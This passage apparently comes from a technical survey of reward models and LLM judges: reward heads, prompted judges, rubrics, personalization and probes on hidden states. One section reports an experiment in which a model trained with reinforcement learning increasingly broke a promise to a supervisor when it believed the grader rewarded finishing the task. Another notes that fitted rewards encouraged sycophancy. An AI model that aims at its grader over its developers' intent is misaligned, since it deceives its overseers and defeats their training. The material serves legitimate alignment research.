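
Even a reward model that reproduces its source perfectly can train a policy to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. A head amplifies the preferences of the people who labelled its data. When Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copying, for example, the policy learned to copy. A prompted judge amplifies choices made by the company that built it, such as which example replies to train on and what to treat as harmful. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge's advantage on harmlessness may be due as much to how Google tuned it as to the prompt.

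Part of a head's standard also comes from the model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with this method, a head built on Google's Gemma ranked forms of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

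The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Heads built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while heads built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma heads included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement for Llama heads. The underlying models differed in the same way in how likely they were to give these words as answers, even before instruction tuning.

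The team tested whether preference data removes the difference by training heads on small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. With roughly 100,000 pairs, the two came close together, but heads built on Qwen still differed from both. Another group's Llama and Gemma heads remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method is designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its values.

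Many projects use far fewer than 100,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues kept about 7,000, so a head like theirs could easily retain leanings from its base model that no annotator expressed. But one-word answers are a narrow test, and a difference between two heads doesn't show which is further from what people want. An ensemble built on a single base model would share its leanings, so a team that wants to detect them should train heads on at least two base models.

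A prompted judge may have a worse version of the same problem. Christian and colleagues found these leanings in the instruction-tuned models themselves, and a prompted judge gets no new preference data that could weaken them. However, the researchers measured which words those models would say, not how they would judge other models' answers.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

A policy may also learn to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that. While the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a policy behaves exactly like one that aims for what they intend, so training doesn't favour either. Their behaviour differs once the first policy predicts that the grader will reward something else.

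In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards affects its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

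Early in training, the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

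The grader in these documents was an automated one for code, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be with a reward head or a prompted judge. Højmark and colleagues include reward models in their definition of a grader, and the reasoning applies to both kinds of grader. A more accurate reward model would leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, but it would give just as much reward to a policy that aimed only for a high score.

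## How easily does each move to a new task or a changed standard?

Rewriting the prompt is enough to move a prompted judge to a new task, and this can take minutes, while a reward head usually needs new labels. The judge's advantage shrinks when people can't put the standard into words, because their labels can then carry information that no prompt contains.

### One question for each attribute

In a second experiment with film reviews, Gallego kept GPT-2 as the policy and Flan-T5-large as the judge and changed only the question, training a separate copy of the policy for each of three questions. The reward is the judge's probability of "Yes", and the last column shows how closely the reward's ranking of the reviews matched the ranking from ratings by GPT-3.5, a larger model.

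| Attribute in the question | Reward before | Reward after | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focuses on boring characters | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Focuses on an amazing and thrilling plot | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Sounds professional | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

This is weak evidence that the reviews gained the attributes. The judge that trained each policy also produced the rewards in the table, so their rise mainly shows that the training worked. The only outside check was a correlation of 0.63 with ratings from another model, GPT-3.5, which doesn't establish whether those ratings rose too. One trained review scored 0.75 for "boring characters" by attacking the acting, the script and the cast, without calling any character boring, so Flan-T5 may have been responding to general negativity.

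In a test on toxic text, Gallego prompted the judge to decide whether a text contained toxic speech. This test had a better check, because two separate hate-speech classifiers scored the results. For a policy with 410 million parameters, the average score fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on one classifier and from 0.07 to 0.02 on the other.

Developers can reverse a prompted judge's standard without writing a new question, by flipping the sign of the reward. Gallego trained one model on answers about gun ownership with the question "Is the AI against guns?", then trained another copy with the sign flipped. The judge's average probability of "against" started at 0.39, rose to 0.72 with the original reward, and fell to 0.14 with the flipped one.

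### A description or a few examples

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed reward models that take a natural-language instruction as input. Kwon and colleagues later tested a version of this idea with GPT-3 and compared it with supervised learning from the same examples.

One test used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The user's standard might be to reject any offer below 30%, but the rule was not in the prompt. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and the supervised model were about equally accurate. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the supervised model got worse. Removing the explanation cut GPT-3's accuracy by an average of about 32%.

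The team also trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a particular style, such as stubborn or competitive. The prompt contained three sample negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and an explanation. GPT-3 labelled new negotiations correctly 90% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the supervised model, which needed hundreds more labels to match GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's rewards showed the right style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

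In a small study, ten people chose their own styles and supplied the examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the resulting agents 3.72 for matching the style. Agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed got 1.56.

These results probably overstate how many labels a modern reward head would need. The supervised model's input was structured data instead of text, so it couldn't use the explanations or anything a language model learns in pretraining.

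### Principles instead of harmlessness labels

Anthropic changed its standard in 2022. Its crowdworkers had often chosen evasive replies as less harmful, and policies trained on their choices gave canned refusals to sensitive questions. The company now wanted an assistant that would engage with such questions and explain its objections.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles instead of collecting new harmlessness labels. One was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. For each of 182,831 pairs of replies, a language model chose the reply that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. The team found that mixing principles made the reward model more robust than using one throughout. The policy trained with this reward model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than policies trained on human harmlessness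 labels.

That comparison favoured the principles in one respect. The team told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two harmless replies, but the human-label policies had been trained on choices made under the old instructions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that out-of-date labels hurt performance than that a model's labels are better than people's.

The team also compared prompted models with preference models, its name for reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices. The test used 438 pairs of replies that the researchers had written and ranked. Writing out their reasoning made the larger prompted models considerably more accurate. At 52 billion parameters, they approached the preference models' accuracy, and the trend suggested that larger prompted models would match it. Some pairs set an evasive reply against a better one, so the test partly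 reflected the new standard.

Principles may need revision after training starts. Policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The replies seemed to improve, but the researchers judged this only by reading them.

Written principles are also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, which are hard to summarise. Anyone can read 16 sentences and object to one of them. But the researchers picked these principles informally and thought a wider group of people should write future ones.

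### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric lists what matters for a particular request, whereas general principles leave the judge to work that out. Lambert describes how rubrics spread through reinforcement learning in late 2024 and 2025, as developers looked for criteria that were nearly checkable for tasks without a checkable answer. One published rubric, for a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, has ten criteria. They include hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and softer principles, such as engaging language.

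A language model usually writes the rubric, following instructions written by people. For science questions, one set of instructions has the model write 7 to 20 criteria based on the question and a reference answer. Essential, important and optional criteria get weights from 1 to 5, while criteria describing common mistakes get −1 or −2. Writing a separate rubric for each prompt becomes expensive, so developers often start from a general rubric for the whole field.

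One simple way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divide by the total of the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise. For the beach post, suppose mentioning the first date has a weight of 5, the request for tips 4, and how recently the couple met 3. Summary B meets the first two criteria and scores 9/12, or 0.75. Summary A meets the last two and scores 7/12, or 0.58. If the first date had a weight of only 2, A would win by 7/9 to 6/9. The criteria are easy to agree on, but the weights decide the result, and here a model chooses them unless someone steps in.

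Rubrics improved the policies in some of the experiments described earlier, but not always more than a good reward head did. A model-written rubric also can't add a preference that the model hasn't learned.

### Standards that nobody has written down

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often can't fully explain why they prefer one answer. Comparisons reveal their criteria indirectly. For example, an editor may reliably pick the better of two story openings but be unable to write instructions that would let someone else do so.

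There is some evidence of this in creative writing, where Ye and colleagues' reward head predicted the annotators' choices much better than GPT-4o did with a general prompt. But the team didn't test whether GPT-4o would have done as well with a careful description of the annotators' taste.

Other standards are local, such as a company's rules about tone, which may not appear in any public text. The judge can read these rules if they are in a style guide, but if they exist only in the habits of a few editors, the company needs examples of those editors' choices. Lambert thinks most teams don't need to train their own judge, except for tasks that depend on a lot of private information.

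A writing sample may convey one person's style to a judge better than a description. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes a judge trained to reason about personal preferences from as little as one example of the user's writing. The judge also did well on genres absent from its training data. Among ordinary prompted models, larger ones were better at this task.

When users disagree about the standard, more information doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want detailed ones. A policy that treats everyone alike can satisfy at most 60% of them, whether its reward comes from a prompt or from pooled labels. It could satisfy everyone if it knew which kind of user was asking and answered accordingly.

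*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* gives a reason to doubt judges on preferences outside the mainstream. The researchers compared hidden states for preferred and rejected answers in PRISM, a dataset of choices by 1,500 people in 75 countries. In a pretrained model, the averages of the two groups were clearly separated. After instruction tuning and preference training, the gap was much smaller or gone, although the same kind of training tended to widen it on standard datasets. This suggests that tuning a model to common preferences can make other preferences harder to detect in its hidden states. It doesn't prove that the tuned models would judge PRISM badly, which the researchers didn't report testing.

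Prompted judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were tested on three standard datasets. On HH-RLHF, which has human labels, none did meaningfully better than guessing. A linear probe fitted to 500 labels reached 57–62% accuracy, near the 63% rate at which annotators agree with each other. Automated prompt rewriting barely helped the smallest judge. The largest judge reached 71% on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model.

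Stronger judges predict human preferences of this kind more accurately, as the largest PaLM 2 model did in Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness. A more capable judge may therefore be enough for some preferences that seem to require human labels.

### Reward heads for individual people

One person can't supply thousands of comparisons. Barreto and colleagues' solution is to learn a set of shared features from many people, then fit only a few personal weights for each new user:

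$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here φ<sub>j</sub> is a feature of the answer, such as how formal it is, and λ<sub>u,j</sub> is how much user *u* likes or dislikes that feature. With the features fixed, fitting the weights is logistic regression, as with a head on a frozen model, but with perhaps six weights to learn instead of thousands.

The team also derived a limit on how far a model's error on new users can differ from its error in training. With *m* people giving *n* comparisons each, and *m* large, the limit is roughly proportional to

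$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where *V*<sub>within</sub> is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons and *V*<sub>between</sub> is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Asking the same people more questions shrinks only the *V*<sub>within</sub> term. For a fixed budget, a developer who wants features that work for strangers should therefore ask many people a few questions each.

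Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tested a similar method with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

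The software selected the pairs it expected to reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Oh and colleagues, however, found that random selection is hard to beat when training a whole policy. The results may differ because there is much less to learn when estimating a handful of weights.

The team also compared adapting answers to choices with following instructions that PRISM participants had written about how they wanted a model to behave. Answers that followed the instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for answers adapted to five choices and 80.2% for those adapted to ten. But most of the labels came from language models playing the participants, and a language model also picked the winners. Since a model could act out those preferences from a prompt, they are not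 good examples of preferences that words can't express.

Results on real people's choices are less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. Both parts were fitted to frozen hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using PRISM and a second dataset, Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the typical user had supplied 225 pairs.

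They also tried fitting weights for 60 new users from 5 to 50 pairs each, but this never beat using the shared weights for everyone. With five pairs, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The method could find personal preferences when they were present. After the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's hidden states, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They also report that a data preparation bug affected the higher published accuracies of LoRe, an earlier method of this kind.

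*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On three datasets, a system that used only a profile of the user's content, with no preference labels, matched the best personal reward model. Swapping in another user's fitted weights hardly changed the score of the chosen text. That score was based on ROUGE, though, which may miss differences readers care about.

These findings cast doubt on how much of the 67% win rate came from personal tastes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the adapted answers with GPT-4o's defaults, not with answers adapted to the whole group, so a style that most volunteers liked could explain much of the gain. The findings don't show that people have the same tastes, though. Eldagla and colleagues note that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the hidden states encode differently.

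Two other methods are designed to learn more from a few choices. *FaST* (2025) scores answers on a fixed set of features and learns a person's weights from a short questionnaire. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each person's comparisons with a shared pool of unlabelled answers. Neither would help if the features left out what the person cares about.

### Tasks beyond the judge's competence

A judge can define a standard correctly and still misapply it. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 which outcomes of simple two-player games were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. GPT-3 defined the term correctly but misidentified some outcomes. Across this and three other objectives, it labelled 61% of cases correctly. Its accuracy usually fell when the team shuffled the payoffs of these well-known games, so it may have been partly reproducing memorized answers.

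Today's models would handle those games easily, but the same gap can appear wherever a judge checks work it couldn't do itself. Neither a clearer prompt nor labels from people without the relevant training would supply the missing ability, since training a reward head on those labels rewards answers that look right to a non-expert.

Experts can compare answers, which is expensive, or write reference answers. The science rubrics that Lambert describes use reference answers to produce criteria that a non-expert could apply. An expert then has to work only once per prompt, however many answers the policy writes. This approach fails when the policy finds a valid solution that the reference doesn't cover, and it doesn't help with problems that no expert has solved.

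### A worked case: preferring shorter answers

Suppose the team working on summaries decides that, when two are equally complete, the shorter one is better unless the user asked for detail.

A judge that compares summaries can use that sentence almost word for word. A judge that rates one summary at a time has nothing to compare the length with, so its prompt needs a rule such as "take off a point for each detail the reader could do without".

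If the judge uses the rubric above, the team could add a criterion for conciseness. Suppose summary A meets it and summary B doesn't. With a weight of 2, they tie at 9/14. With a weight of 3, A wins by 10/15 to 9/15, although it leaves out the first date. The team wanted brevity to matter only between equally complete summaries, so the conciseness points should go only to summaries that meet the essential criteria.

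The team should then run the old and new prompts on a few hundred pairs from the current policy and read the cases where the verdict changed. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the new instruction may have too little effect.

The reward head still reflects the old standard. The quickest change is to subtract a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \times \text{length}(y)$$

In the earlier example, the head scored B at 1.2 and A at 0.4. If B has 40 tokens and A has 25, A scores higher once the length penalty λ exceeds 0.8/15, or about 0.053 per token. The team can set λ by hand or fit it to a small number of new comparisons. But the penalty applies to every request, even those for detailed answers, and it lowers the score for useful facts as much as for padding.

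Teaching the head those exceptions takes new labels, but fewer than starting again would. If the new standard only gives more weight to brevity, every old label that favored the shorter summary is still correct. If the longer summary won in 60% of 50,000 pairs, the team has 30,000 labels to recheck. A judge with the new prompt could recheck them cheaply, but the head would then learn to weigh brevity as the judge does.

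A reward head with shared features and adjustable weights might need much less new feedback. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated data, one learned feature ranged from concise to elaborate. With such a feature, whoever sets the new policy could make 10 or 15 comparisons, and the software would refit the weights.

With either system, the team still has to retrain the policy. If the KL penalty is measured from the old policy, it will work against the move to shorter summaries. The reward head will also become less accurate as the summaries get shorter, even if the length penalty was right at first.

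## Can a few human labels correct a prompted judge?

A few hundred human labels can correct a prompted judge when its mistakes follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. On ordinary preference pairs, the labels often add little beyond showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which needs no labels. Developers can use the labels to train a probe on the judge's hidden states, check its answers to narrow questions, find the pairs that people should decide, or fine-tune the judge.

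### A probe on the hidden states

A probe learns a new direction from labels, often at an earlier layer, instead of reading the verdict along the direction that earlier training fixed.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, built their probes from pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. For the beach post, one prompt would show both summaries and end with "the more faithful summary is Choice 1", and its copy would end with "Choice 2". The software takes the last token's hidden state from each prompt, *h*₁ and *h*₂. It then subtracts the average for that ending over the whole dataset, μ₁ or μ₂, which removes the effect of the digit itself. Logistic regression fits *w* in

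$$P(\text{summary 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [(h_1-\mu_1)-(h_2-\mu_2)]\big)$$

Taking the difference cancels whatever the two prompts share, including the post and both summaries. What remains should mostly reflect whether the last claim fits the model's own reading of the summaries. If so, the differences should vary most along the direction that separates true claims from false ones, and principal component analysis can find that direction without labels. It doesn't determine which end means "better", so someone still needs a few labels to set the sign.

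On six datasets about text quality and common sense, this direction, found without labels, beat prompting in every test but one, which used the smallest model. Training the probe on 5,000 labels often raised agreement further, especially on text quality, where annotators' tastes matter more.

A probe seems most useful when a judge's output probabilities are unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of scoring single answers on ten sets of preference pairs. For Qwen3 14B, the probability-weighted rating averaged only 64% accuracy, while a probe reached 78%. But asking the model whether the answer was good, and using the probability of "yes" as the score, also reached 78% without any training. For Phi-4, the weighted rating already scored 80%, and the probes did no better. It is therefore worth asking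 the judge a different question before collecting labels.

### Pairs designed to fool the judge

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the largest study of such probes. One of its tests used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, which consists of pairs in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts of 50 open judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, although the median judge scored 89% on the easy part. A probe trained on the same judges' hidden states reached 84.6% on the adversarial part.

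The probe might have learned to prefer short answers, because picking the shorter one is right 79.9% of the time on this set. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove whatever could be explained by nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and then retrained the probe. It still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In another check, on pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. The hidden states therefore hold information about quality that the verdicts miss, but much of the jump to 84.6% probably came from surface cues.

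The team also tested a much smaller probe. At each layer ℓ, it applies the model's own output vectors to the hidden state, which gives the verdict *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> that the model would reach if it stopped there. The labels determine only how much weight each layer gets:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{\ell} a_\ell v_\ell$$

For a model with 40 layers, that makes 41 numbers to learn. The table shows average accuracy over the 50 judges. The first column of figures gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

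| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Both orders averaged | Small probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
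| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% |
| Average | 66% | 57.7% | 62.5% | 69.4% |

On average, the probe gains 12 points over the raw verdict, but only 7 over the average of both orders. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the benchmarks where length predicts the label. On Chatbot Arena it is less than a point, and on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF the probe does slightly worse.

Mukherjee and Sitaram turn this into a test that a team can run before training a probe. The team fits a length-only classifier to its labelled sample. If the classifier picks the winner less than about 75% of the time, averaging both orders is probably enough. Across the eight benchmarks, the classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain over the raw verdict. The threshold is a rule of thumb from these benchmarks, and the test detects only one kind of error. For example, a judge could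 be wrong about a company's unwritten rules on tone even when length doesn't predict the winner.

Fixes that need no human labels helped less than the probe. With 256 labels for each of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, the probe averaged 68.2%. Telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%, averaging both orders gave 60.0%, and taking the majority of five verdicts gave 58.1%. The probe's advantage again came from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar.

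Probes are harder to apply to new data. When trained on seven of the eight benchmarks and tested on the one left out, they beat the raw verdict on only one of the eight. Because the policy's answers keep changing during reinforcement learning, a probe may need fresh labels as often as a reward head does, although it needs fewer each time. The probes also brought no gain on two sets of human rubric scores for answers in Indian languages, where the judge rated answers one at a time and so could not compare two by length or position.

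### Information a judge holds and information it uses

A successful probe shows that someone with labels can decode the preference from the judge's hidden states. This doesn't prove that the judge computed the right answer and failed to output it, because the hidden states encode a great deal about the text, and a probe trained on labels may combine features that the judge never combined.

An intervention is needed to show that hidden states affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram replaced a judge's hidden state, partway through its computation, with one from a different run. In the median judge, the replacement first flipped the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers. The verdict therefore depends on those states, but the experiment doesn't show, and the team doesn't claim, that it depends on the particular information the probe reads.

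In another intervention, the team deleted a direction in the hidden states that carried the judges' length bias. The bias disappeared, but agreement with people didn't improve, as it should have if the bias had merely been overriding a correct verdict. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report preliminary evidence that models need reward-related information for reasoning, but they studied models answering questions rather than judging answers.

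### From 500 labels to a trained policy

A probe fitted to 500 labels can label a much larger dataset for training a policy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* compares this with training the policy directly on the 500 labels, using DPO in both cases. The 500 labels came from HH-RLHF, and the probe labelled 50,000 more pairs.

A language model compared the resulting policies' answers. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, the version trained with the probe's labels won 47% of comparisons, lost 29% and tied the rest. The probe's version also won more often than it lost for three of the four smaller policies, though by only 0.4 points for one of them. The smallest policy did slightly worse with the probe's labels, which were wrong about 40% of the time.

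DPO is sensitive to errors in the labels. The smallest policy lost to one trained on 50,000 human labels 63% of the time. Softening the smallest policy's labels, so that training treats each one as probably right instead of certain, cut that to 33%.

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a similar test on pairs from adversarial LLMBar, labelling them with either a judge's verdicts or a probe. They then trained a small policy on the labels with DPO and measured how often it preferred the right answer in new pairs. It did so 46% of the time with the judge's labels, 79% with the probe's and 83% with human labels. But the test had only 80 pairs, which followed the same length pattern as the training pairs, so a policy that had only learned to prefer short answers would also have scored well. On RewardBench 2, the gains were only 1 to 3 points.

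### A reward head with no human preferences

Developers can sometimes avoid preference labels by damaging a good answer and treating the damaged copy as the worse answer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did this for a reward model that judges answers about images. They made small edits to real image captions, such as changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence". They also shuffled sentences, spliced in the end of another caption, or used a caption from a different image. A program can make 22,000 such pairs in about 10 seconds on one processor core.

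The team froze Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text as input, and trained a linear head to score the original above the edited copy. They used labelled data only to choose which layer to attach the head to. On the 4-billion-parameter version, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer on the main categories of the benchmark used to choose it.

The head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench with a 32-billion-parameter model underneath, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge. The head and GPT-4o scored about the same on two other benchmarks. But on the one benchmark where the team also prompted Qwen3-VL itself to judge, the prompted model averaged 64.6% and the head 59.9%. Some of the head's success against GPT-4o therefore reflects the strength of the model underneath, though the head still takes less compute to run.

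The edited pairs determine what the head learns. If *d* is the hidden state of the original minus that of the edited copy, and training penalises large weights with strength λ, the best head satisfies

$$\lambda w = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\,w\cdot d)\,d\right]$$

where β is a fixed scaling factor. The head's direction is thus an average of the differences between originals and copies, weighted towards difficult pairs as in ordinary preference training. The team tested this by training two heads on different edits, split by how much each edit changed another model's estimate of how well the caption matched the image. The heads scored within a point of each other on the main categories of one benchmark, yet differed by 6.4 points on spotting invented details in another.

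Reward heads trained without annotators can still learn shortcuts. In one safety and bias category, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8%, while the head on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The team traced this gap to length, which the two heads had learned to treat in opposite ways. A head trained to prefer human captions over a model's captions did worse overall, scoring 36% on a whole benchmark, because human and model captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy.

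An edit to the beach post could change "cycling" to "driving". A head trained on such pairs would learn to penalise wrong facts, but the pairs wouldn't show whether omitting the first date is worse than omitting how recently the couple met. Deciding that still requires a human preference or a written rule.

Li and colleagues got a more useful reward by retraining the head on the policy's own mistakes, which automatic checkers identified. After retraining on 3,462 pairs built from these mistakes, best-of-16 sampling with the new head cut the share of captions mentioning an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's default captions. But the retrained head scored lower on the reward benchmarks than the head it replaced. The same checker supplied the caption labels and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error.

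Two models of different strength can also provide preference pairs without labelling. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes to prefer a strong model's answers to a weak model's. On the ten sets of preference pairs, these probes were nearly as accurate as probes trained on GPT-4's preference labels. They were worse at ranking 22 answers to one prompt. For Phi-4, the probe's rank correlation with GPT-5 mini was 0.33, compared with 0.43 for the probe trained on GPT-4's labels. The new prompts in this test came from the same dataset as GPT-4's labels, which may explain part of the gap.

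### Narrow questions and a few weights

A developer can also fit the weights of a rubric's narrow criteria to data, instead of having a person or a model choose the weights. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this method at OpenAI to teach a policy when and how to refuse. Their human annotators had sometimes followed their own ideas where the instructions were vague. For requests about self-harm, for example, some preferred replies that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

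The team broke its policy on refusals into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability φ<sub>i</sub> that each statement is true of an answer. A weighted sum of these probabilities is then added to the score from an ordinary reward head trained on helpfulness:

$$R = R_{\text{head}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

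Suppose the head scores a preachy refusal 1.4 and a plain one 1.0, and both clearly refuse. If "judgmental" has a weight of −1.5 and the judge gives it a probability of 0.9 for the preachy refusal and 0.1 for the plain one, their scores become 0.05 and 0.85. The plain refusal now scores higher, and the developers can see that the "judgmental" term caused the change.

The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used these human labels only to improve the judge's prompts. To fit the weights, they had a model write answers whose ranking they already knew. For a request that the policy should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with deliberate faults and one answer containing the forbidden material. Sparrow, an earlier system that also relied on rules, used more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people.

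The judge has to be capable enough for the questions. On the hand-labelled answers, the largest of four judges was right on 94% of the statements, the next largest on 75% and the smallest on only 44%.

Mu and colleagues measured the balance between safety and usefulness with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. The policy trained with rules scored 97.1, one trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, and one trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7. The human safety labels therefore made the balance worse, mainly by teaching the policy to refuse harmless requests. Better instructions might have improved those labels, so the comparison is stronger evidence that precise rules help than that a model applies them better than people would.

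In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a much broader standard, the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They used a language model to turn it into 329 separately scored criteria and kept 89 that mattered in their experiments. The model they were about to train scored its own candidate answers on each criterion and also ranked the answers. They then fitted a linear model to find the criterion weights that best reproduced the rankings.

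The weights weren't learned from human preferences, but the team notes that they could be. A few hundred human comparisons might be enough to estimate the 89 weights usefully, although the team didn't test this.

The team could also inspect the weights and change them by hand. They found that the fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. Penalising sycophancy made the trained policies much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics absent from training. Other changes had drawbacks. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests, for example, made the policies more helpful but also more willing to give harmful answers.

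A short list of criteria also limits which biases a reward can learn from its labels. When the team trained ordinary reward models on labels with a gender bias, the models largely reproduced it, while the weighted criteria reproduced much less of it. But the team trained its policies to imitate the best answer from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning would be much more likely to find answers that satisfy the criteria without being good.

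### Sending uncertain pairs to people

A small set of labels can also help predict when a judge is likely to be wrong, so that people need to check only those cases. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning judge's verdict was correct. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if it is wrong). When the verdict is wrong, a prediction of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81, while a prediction of 0.6 gets 0.36. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual chance that the verdict is correct.

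The table shows calibration error for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the judge's confidence in its verdicts and how often they were right. The probe's training data came from the same collection as the first row's data.

| Test set | Judge states its confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct against incorrect answers | 13.1 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
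| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The probe needs about a tenth of the computation required to draw ten samples. It did worse on RewardBench because it was too cautious on easy pairs, so people would end up reviewing pairs that the judge had already got right. It also needed more than a few labels, since the team drew on a collection of about 23,000 labelled pairs.

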